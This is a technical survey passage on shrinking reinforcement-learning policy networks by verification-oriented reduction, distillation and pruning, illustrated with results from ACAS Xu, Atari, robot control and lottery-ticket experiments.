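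A proof about the reduced network carries over to the original with t = 0 if the engineer removes only phase-redundant neurons and neurons whose effect cancels before the output. Removing result-preserving neurons also preserves every property of the chosen action, though the scores may change.

To find these neurons, Lahav and Katz first compute bounds on each neuron by optimisation. They then run random inputs through the network and rule out any neuron that switches or has an effect on those inputs. They use a verifier to check the remaining neurons. For instance, to test whether a neuron is result-preserving, they duplicate the part of the network that follows it, replace the neuron in one copy, and use the verifier to check whether any input makes the two copies produce different decisions.

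Lahav and Katz tried this on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Over the whole input domain, only 4.2% of neurons were phase-redundant. Allowing an error of up to 0.01 per neuron raised the total to 4.9%, but the guaranteed bound on the output error grew to 525. Lahav and Katz say their output bounds are far from tight.

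Splitting the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gives 32,768 small regions, changed the result. In a random sample of 50 regions, an average of 82.5% of the neurons could be removed. In some regions, every hidden neuron could be removed, which left a purely linear function, while in another only 58% could be. Quick bound calculations, limited to 10 seconds per query, accounted for about 83% of the removals. The remaining verification queries had a limit of four hours each.

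Most neurons in these networks are useless in any one small region, though few are useless everywhere. A verifier gets much of the benefit of deleting them when it splits a region and finds stable ReLUs in each piece. Deleting the neurons permanently is worthwhile if the engineer wants to check many properties on the same pieces or run the small networks in place of the large one, but it produces thousands of small networks instead of one.

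### Reduced networks that enclose the original

A proof about a reduced network also holds for the original if the reduced network's possible outputs include every output the original could produce, even if the two networks differ. Ladner and Althoff build such networks in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) by merging neurons whose outputs barely vary over the region being checked.

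Suppose that, for every input in some region, one neuron outputs between 0.98 and 1.00 and another outputs between 0.97 and 0.99. Both feed the same later neuron, with weights 2 and −1, so together they contribute between 2 × 0.98 − 0.99 = 0.97 and 2 × 1.00 − 0.97 = 1.03. Ladner and Althoff delete both neurons and add this interval to the later neuron's bias. For each input in the region, the reduced network outputs a range that contains the original network's output. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe output, the original is safe on the whole region.

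Here, by contrast, a proof about the reduced network holds for the original without further work, but an apparent violation may come only from the added width. When that happens, the method keeps more neurons and tries again, returning to the full network in the worst case.

The output ranges can easily become too wide to prove anything useful. Ladner and Althoff report that an earlier method shrank ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total, but its output ranges had radii of up to 10¹⁷. Their own method kept 61% of the neurons for one ACAS Xu property and cut the average verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time spent on the reduction. On networks that classify handwritten digits, it kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified a tiny region around every image.

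The reduced network is valid for any part of the region used to build it, so closed-loop verification can reuse it once a system settles down. In one benchmark, a neural controller must hold a quadrotor drone at a given altitude. Ladner and Althoff took the set of states the drone could be in after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, and reduced the controller for that set. They could use the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining steps. Whenever the drone's possible states left the enlarged set, the verifier switched back to the original.

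Such a network is built for one proof. It outputs ranges instead of actions, so it cannot fly the drone, and it does little to help a reader understand the controller.

### Searching for counterexamples on a pruned copy

Counterexamples need no bound, so the surrogate used to look for them can be very inaccurate. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers with two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In each of 160 problems, the goal was to find a small change to an image that would make the network prefer a given wrong class. They used an optimisation program to search for such changes on a pruned copy, checked every candidate on the original, and stopped as soon as one worked there.

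They compared this with searching the original directly, limiting each search to 300 seconds. The table gives the share of problems on which the pruned copy led to a counterexample faster, not counting retraining time.

| What they removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights, no retraining | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Single weights, then retraining | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
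| Whole neurons, no retraining | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Whole neurons, then retraining | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Sparsity does not guarantee easier verification in the worst case, but here it usually sped up the search. Without retraining, even the most heavily pruned copies were useful, although their accuracy approached that of random guessing. Retraining the copies after removing whole neurons made them better classifiers but worse surrogates. Pham and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the copy away from the original, so the two no longer share the same weak points. When retraining time was included, searching the original directly was generally faster.

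Failing to find a counterexample in the smaller policy proves nothing about the original. A counterexample may also be a whole trajectory. To check it, the engineer has to run the original from the same initial state and let it choose its own actions, because once the original chooses a different action, it reaches different states.

### Replacing the bound with a statistical one

Some original policies are too large for any of these bounds. A controller that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs, and the set of images it might receive is hard to describe. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) distils such controllers into small networks that read the physical state instead, such as a car's position and velocity. It verifies the small networks and estimates from samples how much they still differ from the original controllers.

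One method trains each student to match the teacher's actions while keeping the student's Lipschitz constant low, because steep networks give loose bounds. A closed-loop verifier then computes a tube that contains every trajectory the student could follow from a region of starting states. Next, the method runs teacher and student from 60 random starts in the region and records the greatest distance between the two trajectories for each start. It widens the tube by the 58th smallest of these distances.

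We use the 58th distance because of conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the distances are distributed. If a new start comes from the same distribution as the 60, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 61. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th of the original 60 is therefore at least 58/61, or about 95%. The teacher's trajectory from a randomly drawn start has at least that chance of staying inside the widened tube. This guarantee is weaker than a formal proof, which covers every start, and it no longer holds if the real starts follow a different distribution.

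Geng and colleagues also tried a second version, which bounds the difference between the two controllers' actions and has the verifier propagate that bound through the physics. They tested both versions on a pendulum, MountainCar and a cart that balances a pole. They divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell safe if 10 simulated runs from it all ended in the goal. The table shows the share of safe cells each method verified. "Several" means ten students for MountainCar and four for the other tasks, each trained for its own part of the starting region.

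| Task | No student, sampling only | One student, trajectory bound | Several students, trajectory bound | Several students, action bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| MountainCar | 46.9% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart and pole | 67.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Several specialised students did much better than one on the pendulum, where a single student couldn't imitate the teacher closely enough. The verifier approved less with the action bound because it assumes the worst permitted error at every step. On MountainCar, however, every cell it approved with that bound was safe. With the trajectory bound and ten students, about 2% of the approved cells were unsafe, which is within the 5% that the method allows.

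Distillation can simplify the environment along with the policy. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez learn an abstract decision process, with its own states, transitions and rewards, and a policy that acts on the abstract states. The training objective favours abstract states from which one can recover the real state, the reward and the original policy's action. It also penalises differences between the predicted next abstract state and the one that the real next state maps to. A property proved in the abstract process may not hold in the real system if either the policy or the transitions are wrong, so a guarantee for the real system has to bound both errors.

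### Agreement beyond the tested states

Many distilled policies come with no bound, only a fidelity score, such as 99% agreement with the teacher. The score depends on the test states, which usually come from recorded runs. If 0.1% of those states lie near a hazard, a student that disagrees with the teacher in all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of fidelity.

Testing more samples helps only to a degree. If student and teacher agree on 10,000 independently drawn states, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of states drawn the same way. For a controller that acts ten times a second, that still allows about 11 disagreements an hour. The estimate applies only to states drawn the same way, and a student's small errors can take it to states its teacher never visited. The grid that Dahlin and colleagues used for MountainCar avoids this sampling bias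 by covering the whole state space evenly, but with eight inputs instead of two, the same 100 steps per input would require 10¹⁶ states.

Experiments on other kinds of network show that a simplified model can match the original less closely on unfamiliar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. They then simplified the networks' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions, as researchers do to interpret a model. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training set, but consistently less well on test data that required generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed to generalise when the original succeeded.

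In other cases the simplified version generalised better than the original. Using it to certify the original would then be misleading, because the simplified version would correctly handle unfamiliar situations in which the deployed original fails.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how simplifying a network can remove something it has learned. The experiment used a small feedforward network that had learned two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The researchers kept only the principal components of its internal activity, meaning the directions in which that activity varies most. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance, because the easy feature accounted for more of the variation. If a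 policy's activity likewise varies more with a common manoeuvre than with a rare emergency response, a simplification that keeps only the largest variations could delete the emergency response while preserving the manoeuvre.

Even complete agreement on recorded states doesn't show that two policies decide for the same reasons. Suppose a robot has two forward-facing distance sensors that gave nearly the same reading in every recorded run. The original stops if either sensor detects an obstacle, while the student uses only the left one. The two policies agree on all the recorded data, and an explanation based on the student, that the robot stopped because the left sensor detected something, looks correct each time. But if a narrow post appears in front of the right sensor alone, the original stops and the student drives on. A tester can expose the difference by feeding both networks made-up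 readings that differ between the two sensors.

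## Experiments that distil a policy into a smaller network

An engineer who distils a policy has to decide where the student's training situations come from and what the student should copy from the teacher in each one. Rusu and colleagues introduced the method for deep reinforcement learning in 2015. They took every situation from the teacher's own play and compared three ways of copying its outputs.

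### Recording the teacher

Their teachers were DQN agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. For each game, they froze a trained agent and let it play, taking the action with the highest Q-value 95% of the time and a random action otherwise. At 15 decisions a second, the agent took a random action about every 1.3 seconds, which kept moving the game into situations the agent would not usually reach. At each step they stored the recent screen images and the Q-values of all the actions.

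Each student learned from its teacher's play, and never played or received a reward itself during training. After every hour of play, the student was updated 10,000 times on samples from the latest ten hours. In total, it learned from 500 hours of play, or 27 million decisions, less than half of what its teacher had needed.

### Three losses

Write q for the teacher's Q-values in some state and z for the student's outputs, one per action. A softmax, the formula that Hinton and colleagues used with a temperature, turns z into probabilities s. Rusu and colleagues tried three losses:

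- Best action: −ln s_b, where b is the action with the teacher's highest Q-value.
- Squared error: Σᵢ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/sᵢ), where p is the softmax of q at a chosen temperature. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Squared error on the teacher's Q-values can favour a student that chooses the wrong action. Suppose the teacher gives "left" a Q-value of 1.00, "right" 1.02 and "do nothing" 0.50, so it moves right. A student that outputs 1.02, 1.00 and 0.50 has a squared error of only 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008, but it moves left. A student that outputs 1.30, 1.32 and 0.80 moves right, as the teacher does, but its error is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27, over 300 times larger. Near-ties like this are common in Atari games because a single action, out of 15 a second, rarely changes the final score much. Squared error mainly penalises differences in the overall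 level of the Q-values, which does not affect the decision, and gives very little weight to the small differences between actions that determine it.

The best-action loss has the opposite fault. It treats "right" as the only correct answer and "left" as no better than "do nothing". If noise in the teacher's training puts "right" slightly ahead in one frame and "left" slightly ahead in the next, the student is trained to reproduce that noise.

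The KL loss falls between the two, and the temperature sets where:

| Action | Q-value | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.00 | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| Right | 1.02 | 38.8% | 88.1% |
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 23.1% | practically 0 |

At temperature 1 the target gives the actions nearly equal probabilities, so a small error in the student could put any of them first. At 0.01 the target makes "right" clearly the most probable action, keeps "left" as a plausible second choice and rules out "do nothing". Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature, but Rusu and colleagues lowered it because Q-values lie too close together. They picked 0.01 from four candidates after trials on four games. The best value depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were 100 times larger, temperature 1 would give the probabilities in the last column.

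The comparison of losses used students of the same size as their teachers. The table shows each student's score as a share of its teacher's.

| Loss | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 34% | 99% | 94% | 122% |
| Best action | 78% | 101% | 95% | 148% |
| KL, temperature 0.01 | 95% | 103% | 101% | 155% |

The KL loss also changes the scale of the student's outputs, so they can't be compared directly with the teacher's Q-values. The teacher's Q-values for "right" and "left" differ by 0.02, but the student's outputs must differ by 2 to match the last column of the temperature table.

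### Ten games, three sizes

Rusu and colleagues then used the KL loss to train three smaller students on each of ten games. Many Atari games are so predictable that a network could score well by memorising a sequence of moves from the usual start. To prevent this, the researchers started the test games from 100 positions that human experts had reached early in play, and didn't count the points the experts had scored.

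The table gives results as shares of the teacher's score, for two of the ten games and as a geometric mean over all ten. The ReLU counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Mean score | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,693,362 | 21,632 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% student | 427,874 | 10,816 | 108% | 79% | 143% |
| 7% student | 113,346 | 8,608 | 102% | 49% | 164% |
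| 4% student | 61,954 | 8,544 | 84% | 21% | 137% |

On average, a student could be 15 times smaller than its teacher without scoring lower, but results varied widely between games. The Space Invaders policy got worse with every cut in size, and its smallest student kept only a fifth of the teacher's score.

The smallest student has 27 times fewer parameters than the teacher but only 2.5 times fewer ReLUs. About 95% of the teacher's parameters are in one fully connected layer, which has only 512 ReLUs. Most of the ReLUs are in the convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights at every position in the image but have a separate ReLU for each position. The ReLU count is the relevant measure for a verifier that has to split cases on unstable ReLUs, and the smallest student, with 8,544 ReLUs, is still a very large network for such a verifier.

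In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) shrank the student network to 1.7% of the teacher's parameters, or about 5,000 ReLUs. They trained the teacher and student at the same time. Only the teacher played, but both networks learned from the same stored steps, and the student's loss added DQN's reward-based loss to the KL term. A small network tends to overestimate values if it picks the best next action from its own noisy estimates, so the teacher's network picked that action and the student's network estimated its value.

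Sun and Fazli tested the 1.7% student on three games. Its best scores were 96% of the teacher's best in Ms. Pac-Man, 94% in Space Invaders and 92% in Breakout. These percentages are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they stopped training the teacher and student at the same time, after a short run. A student may need less capacity to match a partly trained teacher than a fully trained one.

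### Whether a small policy needs a large teacher

Rusu and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that small DQNs score considerably lower than large ones, rather than training small DQNs themselves. They attributed this to two causes. A DQN has to represent a series of provisional policies as it learns, and spare capacity helps training avoid poor local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves.

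If so, the disadvantage of starting small should depend on the training algorithm. Green, Vineyard and Koç tested this in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), using the same ten games and PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A PPO actor already outputs action probabilities, so they could use the KL loss without lowering the temperature. The table shows geometric means relative to the large PPO teacher. The last column gives results for the distilled student after another 20 million steps of training in the game itself.

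| Student's size | Trained directly | Distilled | Distilled, then trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 6% | 84% | 85% | 89% |

With PPO, small networks trained directly did nearly as well as distilled ones. The larger distilled student's six-point lead came from one game, Q*bert, where it scored 28,554 and the directly trained network scored 11,646. Without Q*bert, the directly trained network was about 3% ahead on average. A large teacher therefore isn't always necessary, though distillation followed by further training gave the best average at both network sizes.

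### How copying errors build up

Behaviour cloning trains a student only on the teacher's trajectories. Its weakness is that the student's mistakes can lead to states missing from that data. If a distilled MountainCar policy pushes the wrong way once, the car may reach a combination of position and velocity that the teacher never visited. With no training data there, the student is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the teacher's trajectories.

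Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. A mistake at step t can, in the worst case, make all the remaining T − t steps cost 1. Adding this up over the episode gives an extra cost that grows with the square of T. In symbols, with J for the expected total cost:

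J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
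4. Add the new examples to the old ones, train a new student on everything, and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the student that does best in validation.

Step 3 is laborious if the teacher is a person, but if it is a neural network it takes only computation. After enough rounds the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

The term ε is the error of the best available student on the states that the successive students visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, the first bound on the extra cost is 100 and the second is 0.5 plus the constant. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a robot goes over a ledge, u is as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first. A variant of DAgger for distilling policies into decision trees gives more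 weight to the states where a wrong action adds most to the total cost.

More recent theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with behaviour cloning, the student's shortfall in total reward relative to the teacher grows at most in proportion to T if the teacher is deterministic, the student uses the same network at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss (the best-action loss above). In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between student and teacher once they adjusted the rewards for episode length.

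Their main result assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly, which a much smaller network usually can't do. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), the dependence on episode length returns when this assumption fails. Continuous actions, such as motor torques, are harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is stable by itself.

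The Atari students probably did so well when trained only on the teacher's recordings partly because 5% of the teacher's actions were random. These actions took the teacher into states it would otherwise have avoided, and the recordings contained its response to each.

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) distilled a policy for a simulated robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey. A student with about 12,000 parameters, trained only on the teacher's games, saved 67.1% of shots. After one round of DAgger, a student with the same architecture saved 98.7%. Since both networks were the same size, the first student's failures came from its training data rather than a lack of capacity.

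### Letting the student act and earn rewards

Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, separated the effect of the data from the effect of size. He trained students with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, students of the same size, and students three to seven times larger. Each learned in one of three ways. In the first, the teacher acts and the student copies it. In the second, the student acts and copies what the teacher would have done. The third, proximal policy distillation or PPD, also lets the student learn from the rewards it earns. It maximises

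PPO objective − λ × KL divergence from the teacher

where λ sets how strongly the teacher's example counts against the rewards.

The table shows the students' average scores as fractions of the teacher's. Procgen is a set of games with computer-generated levels. Spigler tested the students on levels they had not seen.

| Tasks | Student's size | Teacher acts | Student acts | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
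| 11 Atari games | smaller | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| | same | 100% | 107% | 108% |
| | larger | 107% | 109% | 110% |
| 4 simulated robots | smaller | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| | same | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | larger | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 Procgen games | smaller | 72% | 78% | 93% |
| | same | 84% | 88% | 103% |
| | larger | 91% | 96% | 104% |

Whether the student learned from the teacher's runs or its own mattered most for the small students on Atari, where it made a difference of eight points. It made no difference to the average across the robots, but it did affect the result for the hardest one, a humanoid. On that robot, the teacher scored 4,540, while the small student scored 3,747 when it learned from the teacher's runs and 4,226 when it learned from its own.

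These averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so they don't show the worst failure, which was in the Procgen game Miner. On new levels of that game, the teacher scored 4.57 and the small PPD student scored 1.49. The student the same size as the teacher scored 3.66, and the larger one scored 4.43. Letting the small student act and earn rewards did not make up for its lower capacity in this game.

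PPD can also produce a student that is better than its teacher. Spigler damaged some Atari teachers by adding noise to their weights, which cut their scores to 34% of the original. Large PPD students trained on these teachers reached 64% of the original scores. Such a student can replace its teacher, but it can't be used to explain the teacher's policy because it behaves differently.

### Robot and control policies since 2025

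Compression ratios like those in the Atari experiments are still achievable, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular student will work. Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025) exceeded 15 to 1 in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*. Their policy, developed at the telecoms company Ericsson, chooses among 28 ways of encoding each transmission to a phone, and must do so within microseconds on existing base stations. The teacher, a DQN, has seven layers of 128 neurons and about 105,000 parameters. The smallest student has three layers of 32 neurons and about 3,500 parameters.

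They trained the student network with the KL loss on 20 million states from 1,000 randomly configured simulations. In three scenarios not used in training, its throughput stayed within 0.6% of the teacher's, but its rate of failed transmissions was up to 6.5% higher than the teacher's. The large DQN teacher was clearly useful here, since a network of the student's size that learned directly from rewards achieved 10% to 25% less throughput than the teacher and kept choosing from a small subset of the 28 options.

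This kind of compression also helps a verifier more than compression of Atari policies does. The input is a list of measurements instead of an image, so the network has no convolutional layers. Compression reduced the number of hidden neurons from 896 to 96 and also reduced the number of layers.

How much distillation improves on direct training can depend heavily on the baseline. In *TD-MPC-Opt*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) distilled a 317-million-parameter agent, trained on 30 control tasks, into one with 1 million parameters. The distilled agent scored 28.45, while the original agent of that size scored 18.93. *Knowledge Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reports the same score but a gain of only 2.77% over models trained from scratch.

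Very small policies can also combine the skills of many teachers. *RAPTOR* (2025) distils a collection of teacher policies into a single 2,084-parameter policy for quadrotor drones. A rival drone policy has 55 times as many parameters, but it is not one of the teachers, so the ratio does not measure compression through distillation.

Much of the distillation in robotics does not aim to shrink the network. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025), the student has the same architecture as the teacher but does not use information that only a simulator can provide. Such students usually learn to copy the teacher's actions, often with a squared-error loss. This avoids the problem squared error caused on Atari, because the loss compares actions rather than estimated returns.

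In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) cut a simulated car's policy from 73,986 parameters to 6,210 by removing neurons, after which it failed all five driving tasks. They then distilled the original policy into the smaller network. With the same teacher, loss and amount of training, the smaller network recovered only part of its lost ability when the training states came from only some of the tasks, but passed all five when the states covered them evenly. They also found that a policy's driving could get worse while its action errors stayed well within their tolerance.

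Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, describes a policy that failed after mild compression. The teacher was Octo, a general-purpose robot-arm policy trained on recorded robot data. The student kept 8 of Octo's 12 main layers and 86% of its parameters. The student was practically as accurate as the teacher on recorded data, but in a simulated task of putting an aubergine in a basket, the teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the student in none. In 24 attempts that Jia examined more closely, the student moved the aubergine almost as often as the teacher and grasped it about half as often, but never got it to the basket.

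More training on the original data did not help. Jia then replaced half of the training data with successful runs of the teacher in the simulator used for the test, and left all other settings unchanged. On 36 attempts held back for the final test, the student trained on this mix succeeded 18 times and the teacher 17. Teacher runs from the test simulator were enough, without the runs by the student that DAgger uses.

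## Experiments that prune a policy

Distilling a policy requires choosing the student network's size in advance. Pruning instead removes parts of the large network until performance drops, so the experiment determines the final size.

### Removing weights and removing neurons

Most experiments on policies use magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. It did poorly in Le Cun and colleagues' comparison but needs almost no computation. In one-shot pruning, the engineer trains the network, deletes a chosen share of the weights all at once and retrains the rest. A single large cut is very sensitive to noise, so Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, mostly used iterative pruning, which deletes a small share, retrains, and repeats. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining weights, the share removed after k rounds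 is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With their setting of p = 0.2, twenty rounds remove 98.8% of the weights.

Gradual pruning deletes weights while the network is still learning. Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, raise the sparsity along the curve

s = s_final × (1 − (1 − x)³)

where x is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. Halfway through, the network has already reached 87.5% of its final sparsity, which leaves the second half for small cuts and recovery.

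All these methods can leave every neuron in place, because a neuron is eliminated only when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. In a hidden layer of 256 neurons between two others of the same width, randomly deleting 90% of the weights would leave each neuron with about 26 on either side, and the chance of any neuron losing a whole side would be negligible. Even at 99%, about 85% of the neurons would still have connections on both sides. Neurons that feed a small output layer are eliminated more easily. In a policy with three outputs, each of these neurons has only three outgoing weights, and randomly deleting 90% of the weights would remove all three in 73% of cases. Many experiments therefore prune the output layer lightly or leave it dense.

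Structured pruning removes whole neurons and their weights. Each removal deletes a row from one weight matrix and a column from the next, leaving a smaller dense network. Structured pruning usually reduces performance more than deleting the same number of scattered weights. *RNM-TD3* (2026) uses a compromise called N:M sparsity, in which at most N of every M consecutive weights are non-zero. Some chips can exploit this regular pattern. The method keeps the N largest weights in each group, so every neuron retains some of its inputs.

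Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh (2024) point out in *The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that the pruning function in the PyTorch library only masks neurons. The weight matrices keep their original size until someone rebuilds the network.

### From surviving weights to a smaller dense network

Livne and Cohen (2020), in *PoPS*, found a way to turn sparsity into fewer neurons. Their method, Policy Pruning and Shrinking, works as follows:

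1. Train a large teacher until it solves the task, and record situations from its play together with its outputs.
2. Copy the teacher and prune the copy gradually by magnitude. If its score falls below a set limit, pause and train it on the teacher's outputs, using the KL loss with a low temperature, until it solves the task again. Continue until the sparsity stops rising, and keep the last version that solved the task.
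3. Count the non-zero parameters in each layer.
4. Build a new dense network with about that many parameters in each layer, give it random weights, and train it on the teacher's outputs.
5. Return to step 2 with the new network in place of the copy. Stop when a round no longer shrinks it much.

If step 2 leaves 115 of the 1,152 weights between the two hidden layers of the MountainCar network, step 4 could shrink those layers from 24 and 48 neurons to 8 and 14, because a dense layer with 8 inputs and 14 outputs has 112 weights, about as many as step 2 leaves.

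Livne and Cohen compared this with two ordinary forms of gradual pruning. In one, the pruned network recovered by playing and learning from rewards. In the other, it also learned from the teacher's outputs. Both were unstable, because a policy damaged by pruning plays badly and then trains on the data from that play. The last two columns give the smallest tested size at which each method still solved the task.

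| Task | Score needed | Original parameters | PoPS after one round | PoPS at the end | Final score | Pruning with rewards | Pruning with rewards and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 100,000 | 16.2% | 249 (0.25%) | 199.96 | 50% | 50% |
| Lunar Lander | 200 | 9,000 | 16.7% | 66 (0.73%) | 249 | 90% | 70% |
| Pong | 18 | 1.6 million | 15.8% | 15,000 (0.92%) | 18.9 | 80% | 20% |
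| Pacman | 1,800 | 1.6 million | 8% | 4,000 (0.26%) | 2,050 | 11% | 10% |

One round beat both alternatives in every task, and further rounds shrank the networks by another factor of 17 to 65. Livne and Cohen did not try distilling the teacher directly into a network of the final size. Their results therefore show that pruning is a good way to find a workable size, but not whether the pruned intermediate networks contribute anything else.

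The Lunar Lander policy, which has to land a small spacecraft, started with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. A dense network with eight inputs, three hidden layers of three neurons and four outputs has 67 parameters, so the final policy probably had about nine hidden neurons instead of 192. Nine ReLUs have at most 512 on/off patterns, few enough for a verifier to check one by one. Livne and Cohen wanted policies for cheap hardware and did not attempt such a check.

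### Lottery tickets

Small networks often fail to learn tasks that they have the capacity to perform. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed for image classifiers, attributes this largely to unlucky starting connections and weights. A large network contains very many sparse subnetworks, and one of them may happen to start with connections and weights that would let it learn the task on its own. To find such a "winning ticket", researchers prune iteratively, but after each cut they reset the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training. The pattern of surviving connections is called the mask.

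Yu and colleagues looked for winning tickets in three simple control tasks and nine Atari games. They counted a ticket as winning if it learned better than a random subnetwork of the same size, whether or not it matched the full network. Winning tickets existed in all three control tasks, but the Atari results varied. The advantage over random subnetworks was large in Assault, Seaquest and Berzerk and slight in Breakout and Centipede. In Krull, random subnetworks did as well even at the highest sparsity, probably because the original network was far larger than the game required. In Kangaroo, the full network failed to learn with the settings used for all the games. Pruning improved it, but it still played poorly.

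A winning ticket consists of a mask and a set of initial weights. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) separated the effects of the two by shuffling the surviving weights within each layer while keeping the mask. This usually did little harm. When they also shuffled the mask, the networks tolerated much less pruning. In convolutional networks, the initial weights mattered more.

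The masks were partly readable. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, pruning disconnected the cart's position and velocity and kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, could learn to reach full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, and Ant, a four-legged one, with 22 of 28. In a simplified Space Invaders, the mask kept information about an enemy bullet only when the bullet was one step away from the player.

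Removing inputs could help a verifier because it lowers the exponent in the bound on a network's number of linear pieces, which distillation normally cannot do. For CartPole, the exponent halves. However, this benefit applies to single decisions. A closed-loop proof must still track the cart's position, because an episode fails if the cart runs too far from the centre. A policy that doesn't observe the position cannot correct a slow drift, and a high return over a short episode doesn't rule out such drift.

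Which inputs survive pruning also depends on the network's initial weights. One common initialization method gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, so magnitude pruning removes weights from those layers first. Vischer and colleagues had to shrink the first layer's initial weights tenfold to identify the irrelevant inputs reliably in the small control tasks. An input's survival is therefore weak evidence that the task requires it.

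### Learning a policy and storing it

Vischer and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a trained expert and pruned them in the same way. On CartPole, a swinging two-link pendulum and simulated robots, these networks could lose more weights than networks that learned from rewards before their return fell. The expert supplied a fixed target and steady data, whereas an agent that learns from rewards has to explore, and its data change as its policy changes. A weight that is close to zero at the end of training may have been necessary earlier.

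In *RLx2*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a sharper contrast on Ant. They compared a random fixed mask, a fixed mask taken from an earlier successful run, and a mask that changed during training as the algorithm periodically deleted the smallest weights and added connections where the gradient of the loss was largest. Under imitation, the fixed mask from the successful run did about as well as both the changing mask and a dense network. Under reinforcement learning, only the changing mask came close to the dense network.

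This suggests that storing a policy takes fewer connections than learning it, and that the useful connections change during training. The difficulty may lie partly in the critic. Tan and colleagues made both the actor and the critic sparse in the reinforcement-learning runs, whereas the imitation runs used an expert instead of a critic. Their other results are consistent with this explanation. The table averages results from four simulated robots trained with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, with 95% of the actor's weights and 91% of the critic's removed. Returns are percentages of the dense network's. "Better value learning" means training the critic on rewards from several steps instead of one, and discarding old experience that no longer matches the policy.

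| Network | Ordinary value learning | Better value learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense network with as many parameters | 57.0% | 70.1% |
| Random fixed mask | 59.3% | 83.6% |
| Changing mask | 71.4% | 99.7% |

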